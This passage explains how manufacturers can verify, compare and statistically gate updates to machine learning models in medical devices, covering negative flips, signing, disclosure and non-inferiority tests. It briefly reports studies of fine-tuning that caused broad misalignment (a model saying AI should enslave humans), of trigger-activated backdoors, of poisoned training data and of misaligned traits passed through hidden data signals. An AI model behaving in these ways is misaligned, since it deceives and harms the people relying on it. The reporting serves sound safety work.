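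Tracing by hand takes a lot of work. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly 65% of practitioners called managing changes to requirements a significant challenge. It proposes links that software can follow from a requirement to the parts of the design it affects. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. It expresses each piece of evidence as a measurement or a logical formula and labels what the evidence concerns, so a query can find the evidence a change has invalidated. Its example is a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. For simple devices, a table with one row per change may be enough, and the FDA expects something similar in plans for future changes.

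All these methods depend on somebody having recorded the link. If nobody wrote down that the alarm threshold depends on the scale of the score, neither a person nor a query will find that link.

### Why tracing works less well for neural networks

An engineer who changes one function in ordinary code can search for every other part that uses it, but can't trace a change this way in a neural network, because each weight helps produce the outputs for many different inputs. For example, adding pictures of cyclists in snow to the training data also changes weights that the network uses to find pedestrians in sunshine.

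In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Altering a single weight early in training was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. Networks that had already been trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable, which suggests that fine-tuning is usually less sensitive to such changes than training from scratch. But their stability varied greatly between tasks, and more training beforehand made some language models less stable.

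Networks with different weights can still give the same answers, so Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, compared models' predictions. They trained each type of model 100 times on simulated data and on records of heart attack patients. Changing only a neural network's random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of its training examples, changed its predictions for individual patients about as much as drawing a new training set did. Overall performance hardly changed, and with 5,000 simulated training cases, every type of model averaged between 74.0% and 74.1% accuracy. Logistic regression gave much steadier predictions for individuals, which is a good reason for a manufacturer that expects to retrain its model frequently to choose it when it is equally accurate.

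Changes can also spread well beyond the subject of the new data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of the new model's answers were misaligned, including violent advice and statements that AI should enslave humans, compared with none of the original model's. An engineer who matched "new coding examples" only to coding tests would have missed this. The researchers chose bad data on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary updates cause such problems. The same insecure code had no such effect when the user in each example had asked for it, a detail few reviewers would expect to matter so much.

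For retrained weights, impact analysis can show which tests to add but gives little reason to leave any out. It works better for a new threshold or alarm connection, whose effects engineers can trace much as they would in other software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* accepts targeted tests for minor changes, but fine-tuning on a few thousand examples should not count as minor just because the data set is small.

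### Checking that the installed file is the tested file

Test results apply only to the file that was tested, so the manufacturer has to show that the device is running that file. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The device computes the hash of the file it receives and compares it with the hash of the tested file.

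An attacker who replaces the file could also replace the published hash, so the manufacturer signs the hash with a secret key. The device checks this digital signature with the matching public key. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a signing system that also verifies the signer's identity and records signatures in a log that users can check. The signature should cover the thresholds, preprocessing code and calibration settings as well as the weights.

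A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but developers sometimes sign a different file from the one people run. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied language models whose developers sign the full-precision weights, while users run compressed copies that usually come from someone else. None of 198 popular collections of compressed files recorded enough for an outsider to recreate a file and check it. For four of the collections, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing details, which were a compiler setting for rounding and, in some cases, the precision used in each part of the model. They could then recreate seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. A device maker that compresses its own model can avoid this problem by testing and signing the compressed file.

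Nobody can check the training step in the same way. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that training involves randomness, so an outsider who repeats it will not get an identical file. The paper suggests using hashes to check the repeatable steps, such as preprocessing and compression, and keeping a signed record of how the training was done. An attacker who controls the training computers could still produce a valid record for a sabotaged model.

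### Where the training data came from

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that someone who can add or relabel training examples can teach a model to fail, and that checking the finished model file will not necessarily reveal it. Performance tests may also miss it. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, which ordinary test data would be unlikely to include.

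Manufacturers therefore need to control the data before training starts. They can restrict who may add data and record where each batch came from and who labelled it. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes entering hashes of the data sets in an append-only log before training, so that nobody can alter the record later. The log does not guarantee that the data were sound when they were hashed. The National Academies recommend that a separate team collect the data for verification, which would also force an attacker to corrupt two collections instead of one.

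If another model generated the training data, the record needs to name that model, because reading the data may not reveal a problem passed on from it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on number sequences from a misaligned one. The new model could still become misaligned, even though they had removed every sequence containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

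### Repeating the tests on the target hardware

Developers usually test a candidate on large servers, while the product may run it on a small chip that rounds numbers differently. One chip may round only once when it calculates a × b + c, while another rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Liu and Tsai found that this choice, made while compressing a model, could change the weights in the resulting file. Using one setting everywhere removed the differences on the platforms they tested and worsened a standard measure of text prediction by only 0.06%. A change that small on average could still push an individual patient's score over an alarm threshold if the score was just below it.

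The manufacturer can check for this by running a stored set of inputs, including many close to the threshold, through the final file on the device. Engineers compare each output with the server's and reject the update if the difference exceeds a preset margin. They should repeat the test after a change of chip or library, even if the model's hash is the same, because either change can alter precision or speed, as Bradley notes.

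They also need to time the slowest responses, with the device's other software running. A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second, so if a candidate takes an extra 50 milliseconds to recognise a pedestrian, the car travels another 1.5 metres before it starts to brake.

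## Comparing the old and new models case by case

Once developers know what an update changed, they can run the current and candidate models on the same labelled test cases. The results are usually reported as two averages, such as 95% accuracy for the current model and 96% for the candidate. These averages don't show which cases each model gets wrong, and a candidate with fewer errors overall can still fail on cases that the current model handled correctly.

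In an invented test, both models check the same 10,000 scans for cancer.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Current model wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The candidate corrects 300 of the current model's errors and makes 200 new ones, so it classifies 100 more scans correctly, an accuracy gain of one percentage point. The 200 new errors are called negative flips, which are cases that the current model gets right and the candidate gets wrong. They make up half of the candidate's errors.

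The two averages are not enough to work this out, because they give only the difference between corrected errors and negative flips. With the same averages, the number of negative flips could be anywhere from zero, if the candidate corrected 100 errors and changed nothing else, to 400, if all its errors were new.

The disagreement rate is the share of cases on which the two models give different outputs. If the only possible outputs are "cancer" and "no cancer", the models disagree on 300 + 200 = 500 scans, or 5%. If they name a type of cancer, they may also disagree on some or all of the 200 scans that both get wrong, so the rate could be as high as 7%.

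Developers can measure how often the old and new models disagree without knowing the right answers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that the two models agree on 80% to 99.9% of inputs in realistic updates, so labelling only the cases where they disagree can save a lot of work. However, the disagreement rate does not show which model is right, and it misses changes in the scores behind a decision. If both models output "cancer", they count as agreeing, even if one gives a risk of 55% and the other 95%.

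### A subgroup that gets worse

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 scans came from an older type of scanner.

| | Older scanner | Other scanners | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Corrected errors | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| Negative flips | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Disagreement rate | 8.0% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Current model's accuracy | 94.0% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| Candidate's accuracy | 90.0% | 96.7% | 96.0% |

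At a hospital that owns only the older scanner, the error rate would rise from 6% to 10%, even though the manufacturer reported an improvement. An update gate can prevent this by limiting negative flips in each subgroup, but only in subgroups that someone has defined.

Reading the negative flips can reveal other subgroups. A radiologist would need about 17 hours to read 200 scans at five minutes each, and might notice that many show a metal implant.

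Negative flips also differ in how much harm they do. In the ward monitor example, the update removed 392 false alarms, but each of its 70 negative flips was a missed emergency. A safety-critical system therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of error.

### How researchers measure negative flips

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defined a compatibility score as the share of the current model's correct cases that the candidate also gets right. In the example this is 9,300 / 9,500, or 97.9%. According to *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), Srivastava and colleagues used the same kind of ratio in 2020, and Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers in 2021.

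The negative flip rate originally meant negative flips divided by all cases, which is 200 / 10,000 = 2% in the example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the current model got right, which gives 2.1%. The difference is larger when the current model is less accurate. If it is right on only 40% of cases, the second rate is 2.5 times the first, so anyone comparing published rates has to check which definition each one uses.

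Ordinary retraining can produce many negative flips. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger data set always gave a better AUROC, but the compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. In the worst case, AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new model got 60% of the previously correct cases wrong. Few products start from a model trained on 200 examples, so most real updates should be less disruptive.

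Updates to language models cause negative flips too. Sheng and Lu studied five updates to fairly small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The older versions solved between 43 and 125 of 164 programming problems, and the newer versions failed on 10 to 17 of the problems their predecessors had solved. Each update therefore broke at least 8% of the working solutions. Other flips were factual errors. Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor named the howler monkey.

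Sheng and Lu switched off the randomness in the models' answers, so each question needed only one answer per model. If developers leave the randomness on in their product, they need to ask each question several times to tell a negative flip from chance variation.

Some outputs, such as the outline of a tumour or a forecast of blood glucose, are not simply right or wrong. For written summaries, which have the same problem, Echterhoff and colleagues score each model's output against a reference, then report the share of cases in which the new model scored lower and the average drop. Developers could apply the same method to glucose forecasts by reporting the share of cases in which the new model's error was larger and the average increase.

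Comparisons of the old and new models also count cases in which both are wrong but in different ways, because users may have learned to cope with a familiar mistake. A nurse who knows that a monitor misreads one kind of heart rhythm can allow for it, but may not recognise a new misreading.

### Reducing negative flips

Developers can discourage negative flips during training. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and Bansal and colleagues add a second term to it:

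total loss = L + λ · D

L is the ordinary loss on a case. D equals L if the current model gets that case right, and zero otherwise. The developer chooses λ, the weight on D. With λ = 1, an error on a case that the current model gets right is penalized twice as much as the same error on any other case. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility reduced performance noticeably more.

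Plain distillation from the current model can also keep a candidate close to it, but copies its mistakes. The MUSCLE method of Echterhoff and colleagues is more selective. It further trains a language model that developers have already updated, one word or word fragment at a time. Training pulls the model towards the updated version where it predicts the next piece of text correctly, and towards the old version where it predicts wrongly. This reduced negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. A 40% reduction would still leave 120 of the 200 negative flips in the example.

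Combining several models evens out some of the chance differences between them. *FlipGuard* (2024) also describes "gated fusion", which mixes the predictions of the current and candidate models. Both methods require the product to run more than one model, so they need more memory and may not fit on a small medical device.

Sheng and Lu tried sending only risky cases back to the old model, which requires a warning sign that a case is likely to flip. On multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, the best sign was the new model's confidence. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the same text helped more often. Combining several signs rarely worked better than using the best single one. A manufacturer would have to find a sign that works for its own task and then test the two models together as a new system.

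Keeping the new model close to the current one is a poor aim if the current model is out of date. Hatherley warns that high compatibility can limit how far an update corrects for drift. Hatherley also notes that some conditions, including sepsis, have no agreed definition or test. A negative flip under one definition of sepsis may be a corrected error under another.

### When people rely on the model

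A negative flip is more dangerous if users have learned to trust the model on that kind of case. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a game with workers hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace. Each player labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI. Players earned 4 cents when they accepted correct advice and lost 16 cents when they accepted wrong advice. They could instead compute the answer, which was always right but earned nothing.

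Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). But its errors followed a pattern (for example, it failed on every blue square), and players who worked it out could make money.

Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it did introduce new errors, they did worse than players who kept the 80% version, because they had to learn the pattern again.

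A better model could lower the score because accepting wrong advice loses 16 cents, while accepting correct advice earns only 4. A player who knows the first pattern perfectly accepts advice on 80% of objects and earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. In the worst case, all the updated model's errors fall on objects that the player has learned to trust. A player who keeps the old strategy then earns an average of only 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object.

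These players could not use expertise to judge Marvin's advice, because the game assigned the correct labels at random, whereas a radiologist can overrule advice that looks wrong. But the players found out immediately whether Marvin had been right. A radiologist may wait months, so relearning when to trust an updated model could take much longer in a hospital.

Nobody seems to have directly replicated this experiment. In the closest later work, *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to find matching faces among photographs from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches. The software randomly picked an older or a newer face recognition model for each search, and users were not told which.

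After each search, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous one. They were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as random guessing. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and 62% of cases where it had not.

Tested alone, the newer model was far better at ranking correct matches near the top, with an average precision of 0.79 against the older model's 0.41. Participants identified 62.6% of the correct matches on their screens with the newer model and 56.1% with the older one, and made about as many false matches with each. These percentages exclude correct matches that the model failed to display. The older model failed to display more of them, so the newer model's full benefit was larger than the difference between the percentages.

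The better model did not hurt these users the way Marvin's update had hurt some players. But these users were new to both models, so they had few habits for a change to disrupt.

Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of a photo identification website who knew that a new model was available but not how it differed. The users had to guess at the differences, and their theories contradicted each other. Some thought the new model was better at matching facial details, while another thought the old one took in a wider range of features. One believed the old model was slower, although both took the same time. Another found a match with the old model that the new one missed, which is a negative flip in real use.

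### Update opacity

Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for a related problem, in which even experts who inspect a model cannot say why its output for a case differs from the previous version's. A doctor who sees a changed diagnosis then cannot tell whether the update fixed an error or introduced one, and may assume that the newer version is right.

One objection is that doctors already deal with changing advice from colleagues and clinical guidelines. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change, and that one model can affect far more decisions than one person.

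Hatherley considers several remedies and finds a weakness in each:

- Existing explanation tools, such as a heat map showing which parts of a scan mattered most, describe only the version now running.
- "Bi-factual" explanations would say why the two versions gave different outputs for similar cases. Researchers have done little work on them, and they would only approximate the real reasons, so a plausible but wrong explanation could reassure a doctor who ought to be worried.
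- Update cards would list changes in accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. They may be too general to help with a particular patient, and frequent cards would overload users.
- Thorough testing can show that the candidate is more accurate, but not that doctors will make better decisions with it.
- Higher compatibility leaves fewer changes to explain, at the cost of smaller improvements.
- Interpretable models, such as small decision trees, let users see what changed. Hatherley thinks they may often be the best choice in high-stakes work until the other remedies improve.

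Compatibility has the most direct experimental support of these approaches, because the Marvin experiment compared compatible and incompatible updates of equal accuracy. Interpretable models suit a risk score with a dozen inputs, but a small decision tree probably couldn't analyze a CT scan.

Showing users well-chosen examples may also help. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a simple game-playing agent that collected coloured balls and had to avoid lava. Most then watched the original and updated agents play side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw the board on which they had given their corrections, and others saw the board on which the two agents' scores differed most.

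When the update had made the agent worse overall, 72.7% of participants who saw the most different board chose correctly, compared with 42.0% of those who saw the familiar board. Both groups were about equally satisfied, so satisfaction is weak evidence that people learned anything from a demonstration of an update. The participants were not experts and the game was simple, but a manufacturer could try the same approach by showing clinicians the cases where two versions differ most.

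### Disclosing changes that cross a threshold

Telling users about every small change would make the important ones easy to miss. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose disclosing a change only when it is large enough to matter. The manufacturer chooses measurements, such as accuracy, performance in subgroups and resistance to attack, and divides their possible values into levels. If an update moves the system to a different level, the manufacturer must take stronger action, such as a new assessment or a rollback.

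If the system stays at the same level, the manufacturer calculates how far the measurements have moved since deployment. One simple method is to add up the sizes of all the changes. If the total exceeds a threshold, ε, the manufacturer tells users.

The result depends heavily on what the manufacturer measures. In the example with 10,000 scans, overall accuracy changed by one percentage point. If the manufacturer also tracks accuracy on the older scanner, which changed by four points, the changes add up to five. With a threshold of three points, users would hear about the update only if the manufacturer tracked accuracy on the older scanner. If a candidate had 300 corrected errors and 300 negative flips, overall accuracy would not change, but adding the disagreement rate to the measurements would capture those differences.

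The rule compares each update only with the version first deployed, but users get used to later versions. If one update changes the model's behaviour a lot and the next changes it back, the total change from the original is close to zero, so the rule would not require a notice for the second update. Comparing each update with the last version that users were told about, as well as with the original, would fix this. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measurements and thresholds to each field, and nobody seems to have tested the rule in practice.

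Their hypothetical example is software that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or monitor and reassess. After eight months, new firmware on the hospitals' CT scanners causes drift, and the manufacturer retrains the model and adjusts its threshold. Overall performance improves slightly, but the software now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and its advice on borderline cases flips more often.

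Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short banner inside the software, warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. Tapping it would open a summary of which recommendations changed, for which patients and in which direction. Managers and auditors would get fuller records.

They then imagine that, four days after the update, a doctor keeps a patient over 75 under observation even though the patient needs a transfer. The manufacturer can show that the software still met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the software arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. A notice that the hospital must acknowledge would settle who knew what, but the proposed banner would not help the doctor much, because it warns of a difference without giving its direction. A doctor with minutes to decide may not tap for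 more detail.

### What release notes should contain

The notice that frontline users see should therefore put the direction of the change first. For the stroke software, it could say that the model now recommends transfer more often for patients over 75 with moderate stroke scores, and what the doctor should do about it. A longer release note, in addition to the labelling that the FDA expects for medical devices, should cover:

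- the version number, the installation date and the reason for the update
- any change in accepted inputs, alarm thresholds or the meaning of a score
- accuracy before and after, overall and for each subgroup, with the number of test cases
- the disagreement rate, and the number of corrected errors and negative flips of each kind
- several real cases on which the versions differ most, including some that got worse
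- known weaknesses, and how to report a problem or return to the previous version

Someone who knows the work has to decide which changes matter to users and what users should do differently. Describing a harmful change in a release note does not make the update acceptable. If the update lowers accuracy on the older scanner from 94% to 90%, the manufacturer should normally keep the current model on that scanner rather than ask radiologists to compensate.

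Users need to see the notice before they rely on the new version. If an update installs automatically overnight, the software can show the notice at the start of each person's next shift. But staff can absorb only so many notices. If a hospital can brief its staff only four times a year, that is a good reason to limit updates that noticeably change the model's behaviour to four a year, even if the software could safely install one every night.

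## The statistical test for accepting one update

In the invented cancer test, the candidate was four percentage points less accurate than the current model on 1,000 scans from an older scanner. Suppose the developers had only 100 of those scans, and the candidate corrected 2 errors and made 6 new ones. The measured decline would still be four points, but chance could explain it, because a 90% confidence interval for the true difference would run from a loss of about 8.6 points to a gain of 0.6. The developers could truthfully report no statistically significant decline, and the update would look safer than it did when tested on 1,000 scans.

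They have only failed to find evidence of harm. To rely on the update, they need evidence that any harm is smaller than the tolerance, the largest loss they agreed in advance to accept. If the tolerance is two points, these 100 scans are far from enough to show that.

A non-inferiority test requires that evidence. The method comes from drug trials, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) describes it in a draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). Statisticians calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the new treatment and the old one. They call the new treatment non-inferior only if the interval rules out its being worse by the tolerance or more. A treatment that is worse by exactly the tolerance has a 2.5% chance of passing. According to the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), drug companies usually choose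 this design because they cannot run a trial that aims to show superiority.

### Three decision rules

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) applies the test to model updates and compares it with two weaker rules. Let d be the measured difference in score (candidate minus current model), σ its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in d), and ε the tolerance. For a 5% error rate, z is 1.645.

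In Zhang and colleagues' example, the candidate is truly worse by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10, so the candidate should fail. They give the last two probabilities below, and the same calculation gives the first.

| Rule | Accept the update if | Chance of accepting the harmful candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | d ≥ −ε | 0.067 |
| No detected harm | d + zσ ≥ −ε | 0.558 |
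| Non-inferiority | d − zσ ≥ −ε | 0.00083 |

The "no detected harm" rule accepts any measured difference above −0.05 − 0.1645 = −0.2145. The harmful candidate's true difference of −0.20 is above that threshold, so it passes more than half the time. The non-inferiority rule requires a measured difference of at least −0.05 + 0.1645 = +0.1145, so the same candidate passes only if random error raises its measured difference by more than three standard errors.

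If the developers collected enough data to halve the standard error, the "no detected harm" rule would accept this candidate only about 9% of the time, so a developer who wants to pass that rule has a reason to collect less data. Under the non-inferiority rule, by contrast, too little data makes an acceptable candidate fail.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) shows that a small test set gives little protection against accepting a worse update. It simulated release decisions for software that answers questions from a collection of documents, using 20 to 200 test cases. A point-estimate rule with a three-point tolerance accepted 29.3% to 41.8% of the candidates that had got worse. The paper's statistical gate still accepted 22.2% to 35.1%. That gate blocks a release outright only when the estimated probability of a relevant decline reaches 80%. With 200 cases, the estimate averaged 64% for the worse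 candidates.

The 5% error rate of a non-inferiority test is the chance that a harmful candidate passes. The chance that a candidate that passes is harmful (q in the earlier calculation of whether human review is worthwhile) also depends on what share of the submitted candidates are harmful. Suppose the test passes 5% of harmful candidates and 80% of acceptable ones. If a fifth of all candidates are harmful, about 1.5% of those that pass will be harmful. If nine in ten are harmful, the figure is 36%.

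### Setting the tolerance

With a tolerance of zero, a candidate exactly as good as the current model would pass only 5% of the time, so the developers have to allow some loss or demand a real improvement. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives reasons for allowing a loss, such as the candidate being simpler, cheaper or easier to interpret. Closing a security hole would be another reason.

Zhang and colleagues advise developers to set the tolerance by what a loss of performance would mean in use, not by how uncertain the results are for a candidate they hope to release. It helps to express the tolerance as harm. If a screening programme sees 5,000 cancers a year, a two-percentage-point tolerance on sensitivity permits up to 100 extra missed cancers a year. Choosing the tolerance is therefore a medical decision that the statistician running the test should not make alone, and people have to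 make it before an automatic gate can apply the tolerance.

A tolerance limits the average loss, so it doesn't replace a limit on negative flips, and it gives little protection against very rare failures.

The quality of the test data matters more in a non-inferiority test than in a superiority test. EMA warns that a badly run trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes it easier to conclude wrongly that the new one is non-inferior. Poor test data has the same effect when comparing models. If a tenth of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong at random, every measured difference shrinks by a fifth, so a true loss of 2.5 points appears as 2.0. A test set full of easy cases also hides differences, because both models get nearly everything right.

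### Every subgroup has to pass

The cancer model improved overall but got worse on the older scanner, so a single test on all the scans would have accepted it. Zhang and colleagues run a separate non-inferiority test on each subgroup and accept the candidate only if it passes all of them. Otherwise the current model stays in use.

Statisticians normally make each test stricter when they run many, because more tests give more opportunities for a false result. This procedure needs no such correction because a candidate must pass every test to be released. If the candidate is unacceptably worse on the older scanner, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that scanner, and the other tests can only lower its chance of release. This holds even if the same patients appear in several subgroups.

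Developers need a correction for multiple tests if they want to install the update only in the subgroups where it passed, for example on the newer scanners but not the older one, because each subgroup gives them another chance to install a harmful update. Balachandran's DISCERN procedure, which produces a separate result for each subgroup, therefore divides its permitted error among them.

Zhang and colleagues simulated testing a candidate on 32 subgroups of 512 cases each. The candidate was better in 31 subgroups, but in the other its loss was 0.022, just over the tolerance of 0.02. The "no detected harm" rule released it in 99.7% of 20,000 trials, and the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. With a single subgroup, the "no detected harm" rule had released the harmful candidate in 92.7% of trials. The rate rose with more subgroups because the usual correction for multiple tests makes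 harm harder to detect.

The excess harm in that simulation was tiny, so the 99.7% doesn't mean badly damaged models would pass as often. But with these numbers, a subgroup would have to lose about 0.046, more than twice the tolerance, before the rule rejected the candidate even half the time.

Requiring every subgroup to pass gives a good candidate more chances to fail by bad luck. The next table shows how often the non-inferiority rule released a candidate that was truly 0.01 better in every subgroup.

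| Test cases per subgroup | 1 subgroup | 8 subgroups | 32 subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 512 | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding the unnecessary correction would have cut the 69.4% to 15.7%.

### How many cases the test needs

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of test cases, n, that is sufficient in each subgroup:

n ≥ W² / (2γ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

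K is the number of subgroups, α is the permitted chance of releasing a harmful candidate, and β is the permitted chance of rejecting a good one. W is the width of the range of possible score differences on one case. If each model scores 0 or 1 on a case, the difference ranges from −1 to +1, so W is 2. The margin γ is the distance between the candidate's true difference and the worst acceptable difference. If the candidate is exactly as good as the current model, γ equals the tolerance.

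Take eight subgroups, a margin of 0.02, a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of accepting a good candidate (so β is 0.2).

1. W² / (2γ²) = 4 / 0.0008 = 5,000.
2. √ln(1/0.05) = √ln 20 ≈ 1.731.
3. √ln(8/0.2) = √ln 40 ≈ 1.921.
4. (1.731 + 1.921)² ≈ 13.33.
5. 5,000 × 13.33 ≈ 66,700.

That is 66,700 labelled cases in each subgroup, or more than half a million in total. Few hospitals could collect 66,700 scans from one old type of scanner.

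The number is so large mainly because the formula assumes almost nothing about the scores except their range. It has to cover the worst case, in which the two models disagree on every scan and each disagreement is equally likely to favour either model. If they disagree on 5% of scans, the variance of the score difference is about a twentieth of that worst case. A standard calculation based on the normal distribution then gives about 1,600 cases per subgroup. The lower disagreement rate reduces the number by a factor of roughly 20, and replacing a guaranteed bound with an approximation roughly halves it again. Zhang and colleagues caution that such approximations are not guaranteed to keep the promised error rate in a finite sample. They suggest exact tests or bounds that use the observed variance as a compromise.

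Halving the margin to 0.01 quadruples the number of cases needed. A candidate that is truly 0.02 better than the current model has an effective margin of 0.04 and needs only a quarter of the original number. Going from 8 subgroups to 32 raises the number of cases needed in each by only about a fifth, but there are four times as many subgroups to fill.

The calculation assumes that both models run on the same cases. In the cancer example, testing each model on a separate set of scans would require each set to be about 1.7 times as large for the same precision. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Scans of the same patient are not, so five scans of one patient carry less information than one scan each of five patients. *Beyond Point Estimates* adapts the non-inferiority test to grouped cases like these.

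Model comparisons often use too few test cases. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined two public rankings of language models. In one, 11 of 40 comparisons had too few cases to separate the two models with a 5% error rate and 80% power. In the other, 4 of 9 had too few, or 6 of 9 after accounting for correlation between questions on the same subject. A widely used shortcut for calculating sample size was also off by about a factor of two when the models performed similarly, as they usually do in an update.

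Zhang and colleagues faced this shortage when they tested their procedure on real data, a set of 1,797 small images of handwritten digits. Each digit was a subgroup with a tolerance of three points and only 35 to 37 test images. They trained a small network, continued its training, and then searched for the best blend of the old and new weights to propose as the update. In five runs, the extra training used only the digits 0 to 4, and the fully updated network's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0%, although the proposed blends stayed close to the original. In five more runs, it used all ten digits, and the fully updated network's average accuracy rose to 95.9%, with the blends slightly lower.

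The gate rejected every proposal in all ten runs. With 36 images, the test subtracts about 41 points from the measured difference to allow for chance, so a candidate needed to score about 38 points better than the current model to pass. That is impossible when the current model is already right more than 90% of the time. Just reducing the allowance to three points would take about 6,658 images per digit. Keeping the current model was right with so little data, but a gate that no candidate can pass also blocks urgent fixes. Before training a candidate, developers should calculate how many test cases the gate needs.

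### Labelling only the disagreements

Balachandran's DISCERN reduces the amount of labelling needed. If two models give the same output for a case, they are both right or both wrong, so that case adds nothing to the difference between their error rates. If they disagree on a share ρ of cases, their error rates can differ by at most ρ.

In the cancer test, the old and new models disagree on 500 of the 10,000 scans, so ρ is 5%. The developers therefore know, before radiologists label any scans, that accuracy on this set has changed by at most five percentage points. To find the exact change, radiologists need to label only those 500.

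DISCERN first runs both models on unlabelled inputs and counts their disagreements. If the upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate ρ falls below the tolerance, the developers can accept the update without labelling any inputs. Otherwise, experts label a random sample of the disagreements, and the software keeps a running confidence interval for the change in the error rate. The update passes once the whole interval lies below the tolerance, and the software raises an alarm once the whole interval lies above zero.

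Developers may check the interval as often as they like, because DISCERN uses wider intervals that allow for continuous checking. With an ordinary 5% test, someone who checks every day and stops at the first pass will accept a harmful candidate much more than 5% of the time. Software may choose which disagreements to label, for example by favouring those that another model flags as suspicious, but the choice must not depend on the outcome. If staff label a case because the patient has complained, the guarantee no longer holds.

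Balachandran tested the method with a one-point tolerance. Of 1,672 runs with acceptable updates, 56% needed no labels. In the 163 runs where the models disagreed on more than 1% of cases, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every case until the same kind of interval allowed a decision. A separate comparison on 29 pairs of models gave medians of 70 and 2,098 labels. DISCERN raised an alarm in 651 of 660 runs where the update raised the error rate by at least two points.

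The 56% depends on how much the updates changed the model's predictions. Most were small changes to the last layer of a classifier, such as storing its weights less precisely, and for each kind of change the old and new models typically disagreed on 0.05% of cases or fewer. Fine-tuned language models in the same paper disagreed with their predecessors on up to 31% of cases. A hospital model retrained after a year of drift will probably need labels. Developers also can't rely on the type of change to predict how much an update will affect the model. One simplification of the weights looked like routine compression but lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points.

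The paper reports 14,233 test runs, but these are replays of stored data through 785 pairs of models, not separate updates. The abstract gives that total alongside a rate of 0.0002 for intervals that missed the true value, but the rate comes from one miss in 4,290 runs, which are part of a main experiment of 6,890. The paper also reports 2,352 pilot runs in one place and 3,336 in another, without explaining the difference. These discrepancies don't affect the 5% guarantee, which rests on a proof. For the language models, the intervals missed the true value in 3 of 140 runs, which is within the 5% limit.

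The proof assumes that the data keep coming from the same source. When Balachandran added sudden bursts of unusual cases, the intervals missed the shifting true value in 15.9% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced the misses to 6.5% of the restarted intervals.

DISCERN's basic result applies only when the loss depends on just the output and the correct answer. It does not cover calibration, which can differ between two models even when their outputs agree, or scores based on human preferences or a judge's opinion of a written answer. Balachandran extends the method to losses that change smoothly with a model's score, replacing ρ with the average change in score, but does not extend it to judged text.

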